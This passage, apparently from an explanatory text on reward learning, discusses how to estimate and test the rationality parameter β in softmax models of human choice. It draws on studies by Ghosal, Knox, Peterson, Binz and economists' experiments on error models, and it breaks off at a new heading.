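Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested whether fitting β in this way leads to better inferences about an unknown reward. Earlier work had mostly left β out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1, or had used one value for every kind of feedback. Their estimator is

β̂ = argmax_β [ β r(c_h) − log Σ_c exp(β r(c)) ]

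where c_h is the option the human chose, the sum covers the choice set, and r(c) is the expected reward of the behaviour that option c stands for. It is the log-likelihood above for a single choice. Ghosal and colleagues applied it to demonstrations, to comparisons, and to people stopping a robot, where the options are the possible stopping times.

The task was to cross a 10-by-10 grid of coloured tiles to a goal in the corner. A reward function assigned a number to each of four colours, and Ghosal and colleagues scaled these numbers to form a vector of length 1. They considered 1,000 such vectors, few enough to calculate the posterior exactly.

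Each simulated person first answered five queries about each of four calibration rewards, and these answers gave β̂. The system then received five answers about a new, unknown reward. Ghosal and colleagues found the best policy for the average of the system's posterior and measured that policy's regret. A regret of 0 means the policy is as good as planning for the true reward, and 1 means it is no better than moving at random.

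When the simulated people followed the softmax rule, the average error in β̂ was about 0.05, and the regret was close to what the system achieved when it was given the true β. A default of β = 1 did much worse when the person was far noisier than that. This is a useful check on the estimator, but the simulated people followed the same rule that the estimator assumes.

The tests with biased people are more informative. These people calculated distorted values and then chose between them by softmax with β = 1. Myopic people discounted the future too steeply. People with an "extremal" bias gave too much weight to the best single moment of a trip. Optimists exaggerated the chance of good outcomes, and pessimists the chance of bad ones, according to

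P̃(s′ | s, a) ∝ P(s′ | s, a) × exp(τ (r(s, a) + γ V(s′)))

with τ above zero for optimists and below zero for pessimists.

For demonstrations, fitting β reduced regret under the myopic and extremal biases. When both biases were present at moderate levels, regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 for a system that knew the exact biases. Fitting did not help with optimism, and regret rose as τ moved away from zero in either direction. With myopic people, fitting also improved inference from comparisons, but it made little difference when the feedback consisted of stopping the robot.

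One possible explanation is that a single β cannot describe an optimist. To check this, Ghosal and colleagues calculated the β that unlimited data would give for each reward function. For myopic people, β hardly varied between rewards, so a value measured on the calibration rewards was also about right for the new one. For optimists, it varied much more. When τ was at its extremes of 40 or −40, the noisy-rational model did not fit well for any reward function.

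A system can fail to recover the reward even when β is stable and the model fits well. When myopic people had a discount factor of 0.1, β̂ barely varied and the model fitted almost perfectly, yet the system did worse than one that accounted for the myopia. This happened because all the candidate rewards fitted about equally well. A person who chooses almost at random would produce the same pattern, since a small β fits that behaviour under any reward.

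### Seven people on a slippery grid

Ghosal and colleagues then ran the procedure on seven people aged 21 to 58. Each person saw five reward functions and gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each. The researchers fitted β on four of the rewards, used it to infer the fifth from the person's feedback, and repeated this for every reward, which made 35 trials.

The researchers deliberately made the demonstrations difficult. The marker moved six times a second, and if the participant did not press a key in time, it kept sliding in the same direction. Comparisons had no time limit, and the screen showed how many steps each path spent on each colour.

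| Feedback | Effect of fitting β, compared with β = 1 | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Lower regret | 0.02 |
| Comparisons | No clear difference | 0.34 |
| System chooses which to ask for | Lower regret, by the widest margin | 0.0001 |

Participants were nearly perfect at the comparisons, so the exact β mattered little there. The benefit was largest when the system could choose its own questions, because β then affects both which questions it chooses and how it interprets the answers. In simulations where people were equally rational in both kinds of feedback, the system learned more from demonstrations when β was high and more from comparisons when β was low. A noisy demonstrator has many options and will often pick one that reveals little, whereas in a comparison the system can choose two informative options to show.

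Seven people are too few to show how β varies across a population, or whether it depends on age or experience with video games. The p-values are probably also too small, because they seem to treat the 35 trials as independent when each person contributed five. If we count people instead of trials, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.016, which would require all seven to do better under the fitted β. Everyone also gave all 25 demonstrations before any comparisons, so practice may explain part of the difference between the two.

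The choice of β = 1 as the baseline also matters. In the simulations with myopic people, a default of 0.5 performed closer to the fitted value than a default of 1 did, and a default of 5 performed much worse. The human result may therefore mean only that 1 was too high for a fast and slippery interface. A sensible lower guess might have done about as well as calibrating each person, but the study did not test this.

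### Why a low guess is safer than a high one

Suppose a commuter values the motorway at 10, a second road at 9 and the hill road at 6, and takes the motorway nine times and the hill road once. An observer considers only two possibilities, that the commuter has these values or that they are indifferent between the roads. With the correct β̂ of 1, the ten trips favour the true values by about 41 to 1. With β̂ four times too low, at 0.25, the trips still favour the true values, by about 10 to 1. With β̂ four times too high, at 4, the single hill-road trip reverses the conclusion, and the odds favour indifference by about 180 to 1.

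Ghosal and colleagues give three propositions to explain this asymmetry. The one that does most of the work concerns mistakes. If the person picks c_h although c* was better, then

P(c_h | r*, β̂) ≤ exp(−β̂ (r*(c*) − r*(c_h)))

where r* is the true reward. Each mistake therefore reduces the likelihood of the true reward exponentially in β̂. For the trip on the hill road, which cost 4 points, the upper limit is 0.37 at β̂ = 0.25, 0.018 at β̂ = 1 and about one in nine million at β̂ = 4.

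Another proposition describes how the system's confidence depends on β̂. At β̂ = 0, the system keeps its prior whatever the person chooses. As β̂ goes to infinity, it rules out every reward function under which the person's choice was not the best available. A system with a high β̂ therefore draws very confident conclusions from the choice, whether or not the choice was a mistake.

The remaining proposition says that if the person chooses optimally, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate for any β̂. It is meant to show that a low β̂ does no harm in that case. The proposition is too strong, because its proof leaves out the softmax denominator. After one trip on the motorway, for example, values of 10, 0 and 0 fit better than the true values of 10, 9 and 6 at any positive β̂. Still, the best of three options has a probability of at least one third under the true reward, however low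 β̂ is, so correct choices cannot make the true reward look very implausible.

The simulations fit this weaker claim. Underestimating β barely affected regret, but it increased the error in the reward estimates. A low guess for β is therefore safer for a system that only needs to plan well than for one that needs to know how much each colour is worth.

Assuming the wrong β can also lead a system to ask the wrong questions. In one simulation, the true β was 10 for comparisons and 0.1 for demonstrations. A system that assumed 1 for both underestimated how informative the comparisons were, and using the correct values to choose questions made a large difference.

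Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (August 2026) found a similar asymmetry with a different algorithm in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their new method approximates the posterior over optimal Q values with a neural network. To test how sensitive it is to β, they simulated demonstrators at four levels of β, from random to optimal, and trained the system on each demonstrator with β set to each of the four values. They repeated this with 30 random seeds and with 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations.

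With little data, the system did best when it assumed a β below the true one. Bajgar and colleagues conclude that, overall, a slight underestimate is better than an overestimate. They measured how closely the system matched the demonstrator's probability of taking the best action, so this is evidence more about predicting behaviour than about recovering the reward. Still, it suggests that the asymmetry is not specific to the soft Q that Ghosal and colleagues used, since the demonstrators in this study chose by the optimal Q.

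### Whether participants pursue the points

A participant may care about saving effort as well as earning points, or may keep doing what worked last time. Smith included effort by writing utility as U(M, E), where M is money and E is the effort of getting it. He conceded in a footnote that payment fixes only the gross value of an action. The net value is indeterminate because the experimenter cannot observe how burdensome the participant finds thinking and acting.

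If the motorway in the driving game takes many extra key presses, and the participant would give up 1.5 points to avoid them, then the motorway, river road and hill road are worth 8.5, 9 and 6 points to the participant. With a β of 1 on these values, the participant takes the motorway on 37% of trips, the river road on 60% and the hill road on 3%. An experimenter who knows only about the points would estimate β at about 0.45 and conclude that the participant is careless.

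In this case the experimenter could detect the problem from the data, because the model predicts that people will choose the motorway more often than the river road at any positive β. If the key presses mattered only as much as losing half a point, people would still choose the motorway most often, and the experimenter could easily mistake the effect for noise. Habit can produce the opposite error, because someone who finds the best route by luck and sticks to it will look more rational than they are.

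This objection applies to the seven-person study. Ghosal and colleagues paid $20 an hour, with a minimum of $15, for a session they expected to last 45 minutes. They spent $105, which is exactly the minimum for each of the seven. Participants earned nothing for points, so the payment did not meet Smith's saliency condition, and if anything they had a reason to hurry. Smith allows that people may enjoy scoring points for their own sake, which would work just as well if they always prefer more points. But he warns that results obtained this way are more likely to depend on the experimenter, the participants and the complexity of the task. Ghosal and colleagues describe their design as assuming that one can "incept" a reward function into someone's head.

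If errors come from a lack of effort, large payments should remove many of them. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested this in 2023, in *Cognitive Biases*, with 1,236 students in Nairobi. The students worked on reasoning problems for no bonus, a bonus of up to $1.30, or a bonus of up to $130, which was more than a month's income. The problems included estimating the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has cancer, and puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong.

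The largest bonus increased response times by about 40%, so the students evidently tried harder. But in five of the six tasks, their error rate did not differ significantly from the rate at ordinary stakes. Performance clearly improved only on the puzzles with tempting wrong answers, by about 0.2 standard deviations. Even at the highest stakes, error rates ranged from 40% to 90%.

This is fairly good news for calibration, since it suggests that many errors in paid experiments don't come from a lack of motivation. But Enke and colleagues studied one-off problems with a correct answer, and higher pay might affect errors caused by time pressure or tired fingers differently. Raising pay also does little to show whether someone is following a habit. The result also raises the question of whether β is a fixed amount per dollar. If it were, multiplying the payments by 100 should almost eliminate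 errors, at least when people know what each option pays.

Participants may instead want the money but misunderstand how to get it, and comprehension tests check for this. In *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition*, Cason and Plott (2014) gave people a card worth $2 and asked for the lowest price at which they would sell it back. A price was then drawn at random. If it was at least as high as the price they had named, they sold the card at the drawn price. Otherwise, they redeemed it for $2.

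The best answer is $2, because a higher answer can only lose a sale at more than $2 and a lower one can only force a sale at less. The experiment failed to recover this known value because some participants misread the rules, apparently thinking they would receive the price they named, as in an ordinary sale. Bull, Courty and colleagues (2019) broadly replicated the result in *Failure of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism in inexperienced subjects*. This kind of mistake shifts everyone who makes it in the same direction, but an analyst who fits β would record it as noise.

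People can understand exactly what earns money and still care about something else, so passing a test of that understanding does not prove that they will act as the theory expects. *Game Form Misconceptions Do Not Explain the Endowment Effect* (2014) studied people's tendency to ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it. The tendency was robust even among participants who could calculate their payoffs correctly and gave the right price for an item of known monetary value.

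Control trials can measure some of these other motives. In some trials, one option can be better in every respect, so that errors suggest inattention. Other trials can offer two routes that earn equal points but take different numbers of key presses. A participant who only wants points should have no preference between them, so a consistent preference for the easier route shows that effort matters. The experimenter can then add points to the harder route until the participant is indifferent, estimate how many points the extra effort is worth, and include that in the reward. Some control designs don't need a known reward because they compare a person's choices with each other.

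These trials can reveal only the motives the experimenter has thought of. Participants may also find the same effort harder at the end of a session than at the start, and a participant who notices an unusually easy trial may concentrate on it more than on the others.

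## Comparing likelihoods on the same human choices

An experimenter who knows the reward can also replace the softmax with a rival formula, fit it to the same choices, and see which predicts people better. A fair comparison needs a good scoring rule, choices not used to fit either formula, and an estimate of how well any formula could predict the choices.

### Scoring the predictions

The usual score is the held-out log-likelihood. The analyst fits each model to part of the data, takes the probability p_i that it gives to each of the n remaining choices, and averages the logarithms:

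score = (1/n) Σ_i log p_i

The negative of this is the cross-entropy loss, where lower is better. A model that gives each of two options a 50% probability has a loss of log 2, or about 0.693. A model that gives only a 1% probability to the option the person chooses has a loss of 4.6 on that choice, so confident errors are penalized heavily.

Accuracy, the share of choices that match the option the model rates most likely, is easier to explain than likelihood but leaves out most of what the noisy-rational model predicts. The softmax rates the same option most likely at every positive β, so accuracy is the same for a β of 0.1 as for a β of 10. Two different formulas can also have the same accuracy. For example, the distracted commuter described earlier chooses the worse of two roads on 10% of trips, whether the value gap is 1 or 4. Fitting the softmax to these trips gives β ≈ 0.76. Fitting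 a lapse model gives a commuter who picks at random on 20% of trips and otherwise takes the better road. Both models rate the better road most likely on every trip, so both are 90% accurate, but the softmax has a loss of 0.405 and the lapse model has a loss of 0.325.

A calibration curve helps locate the problem. The analyst sorts the predictions into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and plots the average prediction in each bin against how often the event happened. If the model is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. The softmax predicts errors on 32% of the small-gap trips and 5% of the large-gap ones, so one point falls well below the diagonal and the other above it. That pattern suggests that errors depend less on the size of the gap than the formula assumes. The loss of 0.405 alone would not show this. The loss is still needed, because the forecaster who predicts "72%" every morning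 would have a perfect calibration curve.

### Free parameters and held-out choices

A model with more free parameters can nearly always fit the data it was trained on at least as well, so the analyst has to correct for flexibility. One way is to penalise each parameter. With k parameters, n choices and a maximised likelihood L, the two standard criteria are

AIC = 2k − 2 log L

BIC = k log n − 2 log L

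and lower is better for both. In a dataset of 1,812 choices, an extra parameter has to raise the log-likelihood by 1 to pay for itself under AIC and by about 3.75 under BIC. These penalties work reasonably well for small models, but a count of parameters is a poor guide to the flexibility of a neural network.

The other way is cross-validation. The analyst divides the data into, say, ten parts, fits the model to nine, scores it on the tenth, and repeats this until each part has been held out once. This needs no separate penalty, because a model that has fitted noise will predict the held-out part badly.

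If the analyst splits the choices at random, the same person appears in both the training and the test data, and a model's test score partly reflects how well it has learnt that person's habits. Holding out whole people tests whether the model predicts the choices of new people, and holding out whole tasks tests whether it predicts choices on new tasks. Someone who plans to estimate β on a calibration task and use it on other tasks should hold out tasks.

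Cross-validation doesn't show whether a model is flexible enough to fit any behaviour. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) proposes a separate measure, restrictiveness, which *Theory as data compression* (2026) describes as a test on synthetic behaviour. The analyst draws prediction rules at random from a set of conceivable ones and checks how closely the model can match them. A quantal response equilibrium with unrestricted errors would have the lowest possible restrictiveness.

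### The noise ceiling and completeness

A loss of 0.405 is hard to judge alone, because nobody could predict the distracted commuter perfectly. Even an analyst who knew the exact error rate would have a loss of 0.325. This is the noise ceiling, the best score that any model could reach given how variable the person is. (It is a ceiling on the score and a floor on the loss.)

Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, use it to define completeness, the fraction of the predictable variation that a model captures:

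completeness = (baseline loss − model loss) / (baseline loss − best achievable loss)

With guessing as the baseline, the softmax model of the distracted commuter has a completeness of (0.693 − 0.405) / (0.693 − 0.325), or about 78%. Fudenberg and colleagues calculated completeness for leading models of how people value lotteries, how they play a game for the first time, and how they make up random sequences.

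The working-paper version, *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019), explains that a model with low completeness is missing structure in the inputs it already has, while a model close to the ceiling can improve only slightly without new inputs. The ceiling depends on the inputs. If the commuter makes mistakes only after a bad night's sleep, adding hours of sleep to the data raises the ceiling, and the old model's completeness falls even though its predictions haven't changed.

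The ceiling is easy to estimate when many people answer exactly the same question. According to *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025), a lookup table that records how often they chose each option will approximate the best achievable prediction. Several studies that used this approach found economic models to be nearly complete on their data. With only one or two answers per question, the table mostly records noise, so it greatly overstates the ceiling when tested on its own data and greatly understates it on new data. Analysts therefore need to cross-validate the ceiling as well as the model, as *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) also notes.

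### Using flexible models to estimate the ceiling

If questions rarely repeat, researchers can train a very flexible model on a large dataset and use its score to estimate the ceiling. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) did this for choices between two gambles. They collected choices on 9,831 problems and trained neural networks with progressively fewer restrictions, testing each on about 1,000 problems left out of its training.

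Their most restricted network is a noisy-rational model with a learned utility function u:

P(A) ∝ exp(η Σ_i u(x_i) p_i)

where gamble A pays x_i with probability p_i, and η plays the role of β. The next network also learns how people distort probabilities, as in prospect theory. The least restricted one takes in everything about both gambles and can output any choice probability. The "mixture" in the table switches between simple utility and probability functions depending on the problem, and uses a fixed error rate when one gamble is better in every respect.

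| Model | Problems where it favours the majority's choice |
|---|---|
| Expected utility with softmax | 81.4% |
| Prospect theory with softmax | 82.3% |
| Mixture of simple theories | 84.2% |
| Unrestricted network | 84.8% |

Accuracy varies by less than four points from top to bottom, which may understate the differences between the theories. Peterson and colleagues mainly compared squared error in the predicted choice proportions, and by that measure the step to the unrestricted network was the largest. The mixture did about as well as the unrestricted network, so most of the missing structure was fairly simple.

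The ranking also depended on the amount of data. Established theories beat the networks on datasets of the size psychologists had used before, but lost on the full dataset. A network trained on too little data will therefore underestimate how accurately people's choices can be predicted. In general, a flexible model's accuracy is only a lower bound on the best achievable accuracy, so completeness figures based on it tend to be too high.

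The ceiling also depends on the participants and the setting. Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, compared Peterson's online data with a smaller laboratory dataset. A network trained on the laboratory data had a squared error (multiplied by 100) of 0.53 on new laboratory problems and 2.77 on online ones. Online participants' choices were closer to 50/50 even when one gamble was plainly better, which suggested that their choices were noisier. Adding guessing and decision noise to the laboratory network reduced its online error to 1.53. A model could therefore be near the ceiling for distracted online workers but far below the ceiling for attentive people in a laboratory.

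#### Centaur

Centaur is the most ambitious attempt at a general predictor. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built it by further training the language model Llama 3.1 70B on 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments, written out as text. Centaur's average loss on the 10% of participants held out from training was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for specialised cognitive models, and it did better than them in all but one experiment.

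This comparison somewhat favors Centaur, which used each person's earlier choices to predict the next one, while the cognitive models used one set of parameters for everybody. Centaur could therefore adapt to a careless person, which a softmax with a shared β cannot do. Part of the 0.12 gap may reflect differences between people that a cognitive model with individual parameters would also capture.

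Binz and colleagues also used Centaur to improve a simpler model. In one experiment, participants chose between two options that several experts had rated. The researchers examined the ten responses where Centaur's predictions improved most on those of a simple rule. In all ten, people had chosen the option with fewer positive ratings, apparently because a more reliable expert liked it. Averaging two rules, one that counts ratings and one that follows the best expert, produced an interpretable model that fitted as well as Centaur.

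Critics have raised two main objections to Centaur. Orr and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not Even Wrong* that it leads towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports tests in which Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. These problems are serious for a theory of the mind but matter less for a noise ceiling, which only has to predict choices in the experiment at hand.

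The other objection is that Centaur may predict well for the wrong reasons. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* suggests that it relies on patterns in people's earlier choices, and Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, question whether it understands the instructions. This objection does affect the ceiling, because if Centaur's accuracy comes mostly from earlier choices, its loss is an unfair target for a model given only the options' values.

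Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested the objection on smaller models trained on the same data. Across 27 experiments, removing the instructions left 84% of the models' advantage over chance. Replacing the details of the stimuli and feedback with phrases such as "some points" eliminated that advantage. This is good evidence that such models use what participants saw, at least on average, though earlier choices can still add to their predictions.

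Oh and Gobet also found that the losses of eight models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, differed by at most 0.028 on familiar experiments but by as much as 0.244 on new ones. They conclude that the models give trustworthy ceilings only for the kinds of experiment they were trained on. The agreement on familiar experiments is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the models share the same data and similar training methods and could all be missing the same things. An experimenter with a new driving task would have to collect enough data to estimate its ceiling.

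### Could the experiment have picked the right model?

Before trusting a comparison, the analyst should check that it works on simulated people whose true model is known.

To check the estimates with parameter recovery, the analyst simulates choices with a known β, fits the model, and compares the estimate with the true value. Ghosal and colleagues ran this kind of test on simulated softmax choosers. Recovery can fail even with unlimited data. If every trip involves a value gap of 1, a softmax with β = 2.2 and no lapses produces errors on 10% of trips, but so does a perfect chooser who lapses on 20% of them. An analyst who fits both β and a lapse rate cannot separate them with that design.

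Model recovery checks the verdict. The analyst simulates data from each candidate, fits all the candidates to every simulated dataset, and counts how often the true one wins. For example, suppose a commuter makes 20 trips, half with a gap of 1 and half with a gap of 4. The softmax and the lapse model each have one free parameter, so the one with the higher maximum likelihood wins. For this small case the probabilities can be worked out exactly:

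| True model | Softmax wins | Lapse model wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, β = 0.76 | 84% | 14% | 1% |
| Lapse model, 10% errors | 26% | 62% | 12% |

The ties occur when the commuter makes no mistakes. If the two models were equally plausible beforehand, a higher likelihood for the softmax would put the odds in its favour at only about 3 to 1. With 200 trips, the true model's log-likelihood would be about 15 units higher on average and would very rarely be the lower of the two.

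The simulation should use the real experiment's sample size because, as Thomas and colleagues point out, a simple model can beat the complex one that generated the data if the dataset is small.

The choice of questions matters at least as much. If every trip had a gap of 1, both models could reproduce any error rate below 50%, so they would tie no matter how many trips there were. Experimenters should therefore simulate the candidate models first and select questions on which their predictions differ. But the average loss then depends on this selection, so a model's lead on the selected questions will usually overstate its lead on ordinary ones.

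### Summed reward against regret

In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) told participants the reward and compared two likelihoods on the same answers. Participants steered a delivery van around a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep lost $50. Each move cost $1 on ordinary road or $2 on brick, and coins and roadblocks changed this amount by $1. After practising, each person saw 40 to 50 pairs of short clips, most three moves long, and said which clip in each pair they preferred.

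The standard likelihood is the Bradley–Terry formula applied to G, the sum of the rewards within a clip.

Knox and colleagues proposed that people instead judge how far a clip departs from the best possible behaviour. In a task without chance events, the regret of a clip is

regret = V(start) − (G + V(end))

where V is the most that the van could still earn from a given square. The likelihood keeps the same logistic curve but uses the difference in regret:

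P(1 over 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (regret₂ − regret₁)))

Suppose two vans start ten moves from the destination on open road. Each can earn at most $41, which is $50 less nine moves of fuel. One van drives three moves towards the destination and the other drives three moves away. Each has spent $3, so the summed-reward model predicts a 50/50 split. But the first van can still earn $44 and the second only $38, so their regrets are 0 and 6. At β = 0.3, the regret model predicts that 86% of people will prefer the clip of the first van.

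The final dataset has 1,812 preferences from 50 people. Knox and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation, fitting one scale factor per model (in effect, β).

| Model | Held-out loss | Typical probability given to the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.693 | 50.0% |
| Summed reward | 0.620 | 53.8% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56.4% |
| Separate weights for start value, summed reward and end value | 0.548 | 57.8% |

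The last column is exp(−loss), the geometric mean of the probabilities. Regret leads summed reward by only 0.047 units of log-likelihood per answer, or odds of about 1.05 to 1. Over 1,812 answers, this adds up to 85 units, which would mean odds of about 10³⁷ to 1 if every answer were independent.

The 1,812 answers are not independent, because each person gave about 36 of them. Someone who always looks at where the van ends up will repeatedly give answers that favour the regret model. If the models' relative scores had a correlation of 0.1 between answers from the same person, the full set would carry about as much information as 400 independent answers. The odds in favour of the regret model would still be over 100 million to 1, so it probably fits this group as a whole better. But a single average does not show whether most people are closer to the regret model or whether a few very consistent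 people produce the result. A better analysis would hold out whole people, calculate the difference in loss between the models for each of the 50, and use the variation between people to put an interval around the average.

A separate test supports the same conclusion. Among pairs of clips with the same difference in summed reward, people still tended to prefer the one in which the van's prospects improved more, with rank correlations of at least 0.3.

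The comparison also lacks a noise ceiling. The model with three weights achieves a loss of 0.548. If that were the best possible loss, summed reward would be 50% complete and regret 83%. If the best possible loss were 0.45, these figures would be 30% and 49%. A lookup table cannot reliably estimate the best possible loss, because the 1,812 answers cover 1,245 different pairs, an average of fewer than 1.5 answers per pair. Asking all 50 people about the same 40 pairs would have given a much better estimate. Answers of "same" also complicate the ceiling, because Knox and colleagues score them as half a vote for each clip, so even a model that predicts them perfectly has a loss of 0.693 on them.

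The three weights suggest that the regret model gives too much weight to the start value. Relative to summed reward, people gave the end value a weight of 0.94 and the start value a weight of 0.53, while the regret model fixes both at 1. Fitting these weights adds two parameters and improves the log-likelihood by about 45 units over regret, far more than needed to justify them under AIC or BIC.

Two features of the data limit how far the results generalise. Knox and colleagues included many pairs on which the models disagree, to help tell the models apart, but this probably widens the gap in loss. They also started with 143 people and removed 58 for poor comprehension and another 35 for preferring a clip in which the van hit a sheep. Adding a lapse rate did not improve the models, but this is weak evidence against lapses because the filter had already removed everyone who made the most obvious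 lapse.

Finally, the participants made comparisons, not demonstrations. They saw both options, so the choice set was known, and they had no controls to misuse. Ghosal and colleagues found that people were nearly perfect at comparisons and much noisier at demonstrations, so neither the fitted β nor the size of the lead should carry over directly to demonstrations.

The two models also make mostly the same predictions for demonstrations. Knox and colleagues note that summed reward and regret give identical predictions for clips that share a starting point and run to the end of the task, if the task is deterministic. Complete demonstrations from one starting point are clips of this kind. For a single action, regret is V(s) − Q(s, a). Since V(s) is the same for every action in a state, a softmax over negative regret equals the softmax over optimal Q values, so the standard action-by-action model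 of demonstrations is already a regret model. If the result does extend to demonstrations, it supports counting future consequences in the value of an action. It does not test the exponential form, because both likelihoods use the same logistic curve.

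## How the chance of an error depends on its cost

The model assumes that people's choices follow the logistic curve that turns a value gap into a probability. Once we know how often someone makes mistakes that lose 1 point, we can use the curve to predict how often they will make mistakes that lose 3. Economists have tested assumptions of this kind since the 1990s, mostly by asking people to choose between gambles.

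### Why two gaps are not enough

Suppose commuters take the better of two roads on 70% of trips when it is worth 1 point more. Then β = log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85, and the softmax predicts that they will take the better road on about 93% of trips when it is worth 3 points more.

If they reach only 80%, no single β fits both gaps. A β of 0.46 gives 80% at a gap of 3 but only 61% at a gap of 1. One remedy is to add lapses, so that the commuter picks a road at random on a fraction ε of trips and follows the softmax on the rest:

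P(better) = ε/2 + (1 − ε) / (1 + exp(−βΔ))

With ε ≈ 0.39 and β ≈ 1.57, this gives 70% and 80%. The fit is not much evidence for lapses, because a model with two free parameters can usually match two percentages. Keeping β at 0.85 and replacing Δ with Δ^0.45 also fits them, as if each extra point mattered less than the one before.

Choices at a third gap can distinguish the two explanations. At a gap of 10, the lapse model predicts that the demonstrator picks the better option just over 80% of the time, because its prediction can never exceed 1 − ε/2. The compressed-gap model predicts 92%. A hundred trips at that gap would usually be enough to tell which prediction is closer.

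### Other models of noise

The simplest rival is the distracted commuter's constant error rate, with a probability e of picking the worse option whatever the gap.

Normally distributed noise gives P(better) = Φ(Δ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ sets the amount of noise. This model is hard to distinguish from the softmax. If both give 70% at Δ = 1, the normal model predicts 94% at Δ = 3 and the softmax predicts 93%. At Δ = 6, the normal model predicts one error in about 1,200 choices and the softmax one in about 160, but a lapse rate of even 2% would hide the difference.

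Range-scaled noise, which Wilcox (2007), in *Stochastically more risk averse*, calls contextual utility, divides the gap by R, the difference in value between the best and worst outcomes in the pair of options:

P(better) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λΔ/R))

The idea comes from experiments on hearing, in which people confused particular tones more often when the overall range of tones was wider. Wilcox also gives a theoretical reason. A very risk-averse person's utility curve can be almost flat over large payments, so the value gaps are tiny. The softmax then predicts that this person will choose almost at random, although we would expect them to pick the safer gamble more reliably than other people do. Dividing the gap by R fixes this because R shrinks too.

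With random preferences, people make no errors at all. They draw a taste w afresh for each choice and then choose perfectly by it:

P(A over B) = Pr(V(A; w) > V(B; w))

In McFadden's random utility model, each option has its own random shock, but here one draw of w affects both options. For example, w might be how much a person dislikes risk today, so that a gamble is worth its average payment minus w times its standard deviation.

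The table compares three choices in which the first option is worth 1 point more on average. The softmax and range-scaled models assume that people value gambles at their average payment. The random-preference model draws w from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.64. All the models are set to give 70% in the first row.

| Choice | Constant error or softmax | Range-scaled noise | Random preferences |
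|---|---|---|---|
| 10 for certain, or a coin flip between 6 and 12 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 10 for certain, or a coin flip between 0 and 18 | 70% | 57% | 57% |
| A 50% chance of 20, or a 45% chance of 20 | 70% | 56% | 100% |

Range-scaled noise can also explain the 80% figure without any lapses. If the gap of 3 came from a choice between 10 for certain and a coin flip between 1.5 and 12.5, R would be 11 instead of 6, and the same λ would give 80%. An experimenter therefore has to vary the gap and the range separately.

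### Experiments with repeated gambles

Economists first compared these models as a by-product of testing whether expected utility or a rival theory best describes how people value gambles. Every such theory needs an account of errors, because no theory fits all of anyone's choices.

Camerer and Harless (1994), in *The Predictive Utility of Generalized Expected Utility Theories*, assumed the same error rate for every question and every person, and applied it to several thousand choices from 23 datasets. Hey and Orme (1994), in *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, assumed normal noise. They asked 80 people 100 questions about pairs of gambles, and repeated the questions several days later. The prizes were £0, £10, £20 and £30, and one question from each session was played for real money. For many participants, they could not establish that several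 of the more elaborate theories were better than expected utility.

Carbone and Hey (1999), in *Which Error Story is Best?*, then fitted both error models to the Hey and Orme data, one person at a time, pairing each model with nine theories of value. After a penalty for extra parameters, the constant error rate generally did better, but people differed a lot. For two of the first four participants, all nine versions with a constant error rate ranked above all nine with normal noise. For another of the four, versions with normal noise took eight of the top nine places. Carbone and Hey concluded that it would be seriously misleading to look for one error model that is best for everybody.

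The split between people is probably real, but there are two reasons to discount the constant error rate's overall lead. The nine theories overlap and use the same answers, so nine wins for one person are much weaker evidence than nine independent wins would be. The scoring also favours the constant rate for anyone who often said they were indifferent. That model treats "indifferent" and the opposite choice as the same mistake and gives each the full error probability, while the normal model divides its probability among three answers. Wilcox reports that only about 2.7% of answers were "indifferent", mostly from a few people, so this can't explain most of the results.

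Loomes and Sugden (1998), in *Testing Different Stochastic Specifications of Risky Choice*, also asked each question twice, which let them test some predictions that do not depend on any theory of value. If someone errs with the same probability e on every question, they should change their answer between sessions with probability 2e(1 − e), whatever they prefer. At e = 0.1 that is 18%, for hard and easy questions alike. Loomes and Sugden found that the constant error rate generally performed poorly. This seems like better evidence than the ranking by Carbone and Hey, because a more flexible theory of value would not change the prediction.

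Wilcox used the Hey and Orme data in 2007 to test which noise model would predict choices over a new set of prizes. He fitted each model to questions with prizes of £0, £10 and £20 or £0, £10 and £30, then used it to predict the answers to questions with prizes of £10, £20 and £30. The probabilities were the same in each set, but people chose the safer gamble 76% of the time in the first two sets and 38% of the time in the third.

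On the new prizes, replacing softmax noise with range-scaled noise improved the log-likelihood by up to 113 units over about 4,000 choices. Replacing expected utility with a theory in which people distort probabilities improved it by at most 21, excluding one noise model that did badly throughout. When Wilcox fitted all three sets of prizes together, the theory of value mattered more, and range-scaled noise was not clearly better than softmax. The importance of the noise model may therefore become clear only when it is used to predict behaviour in a new setting, which is what an analyst does after fitting β on a calibration task.

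Practice does not reliably remove the noise. John Hey tested this in *Does Repetition Improve Consistency?* (2001), with 53 people who each made 500 choices. The noise decreased for some but not for others.

### Options that are worse in every respect

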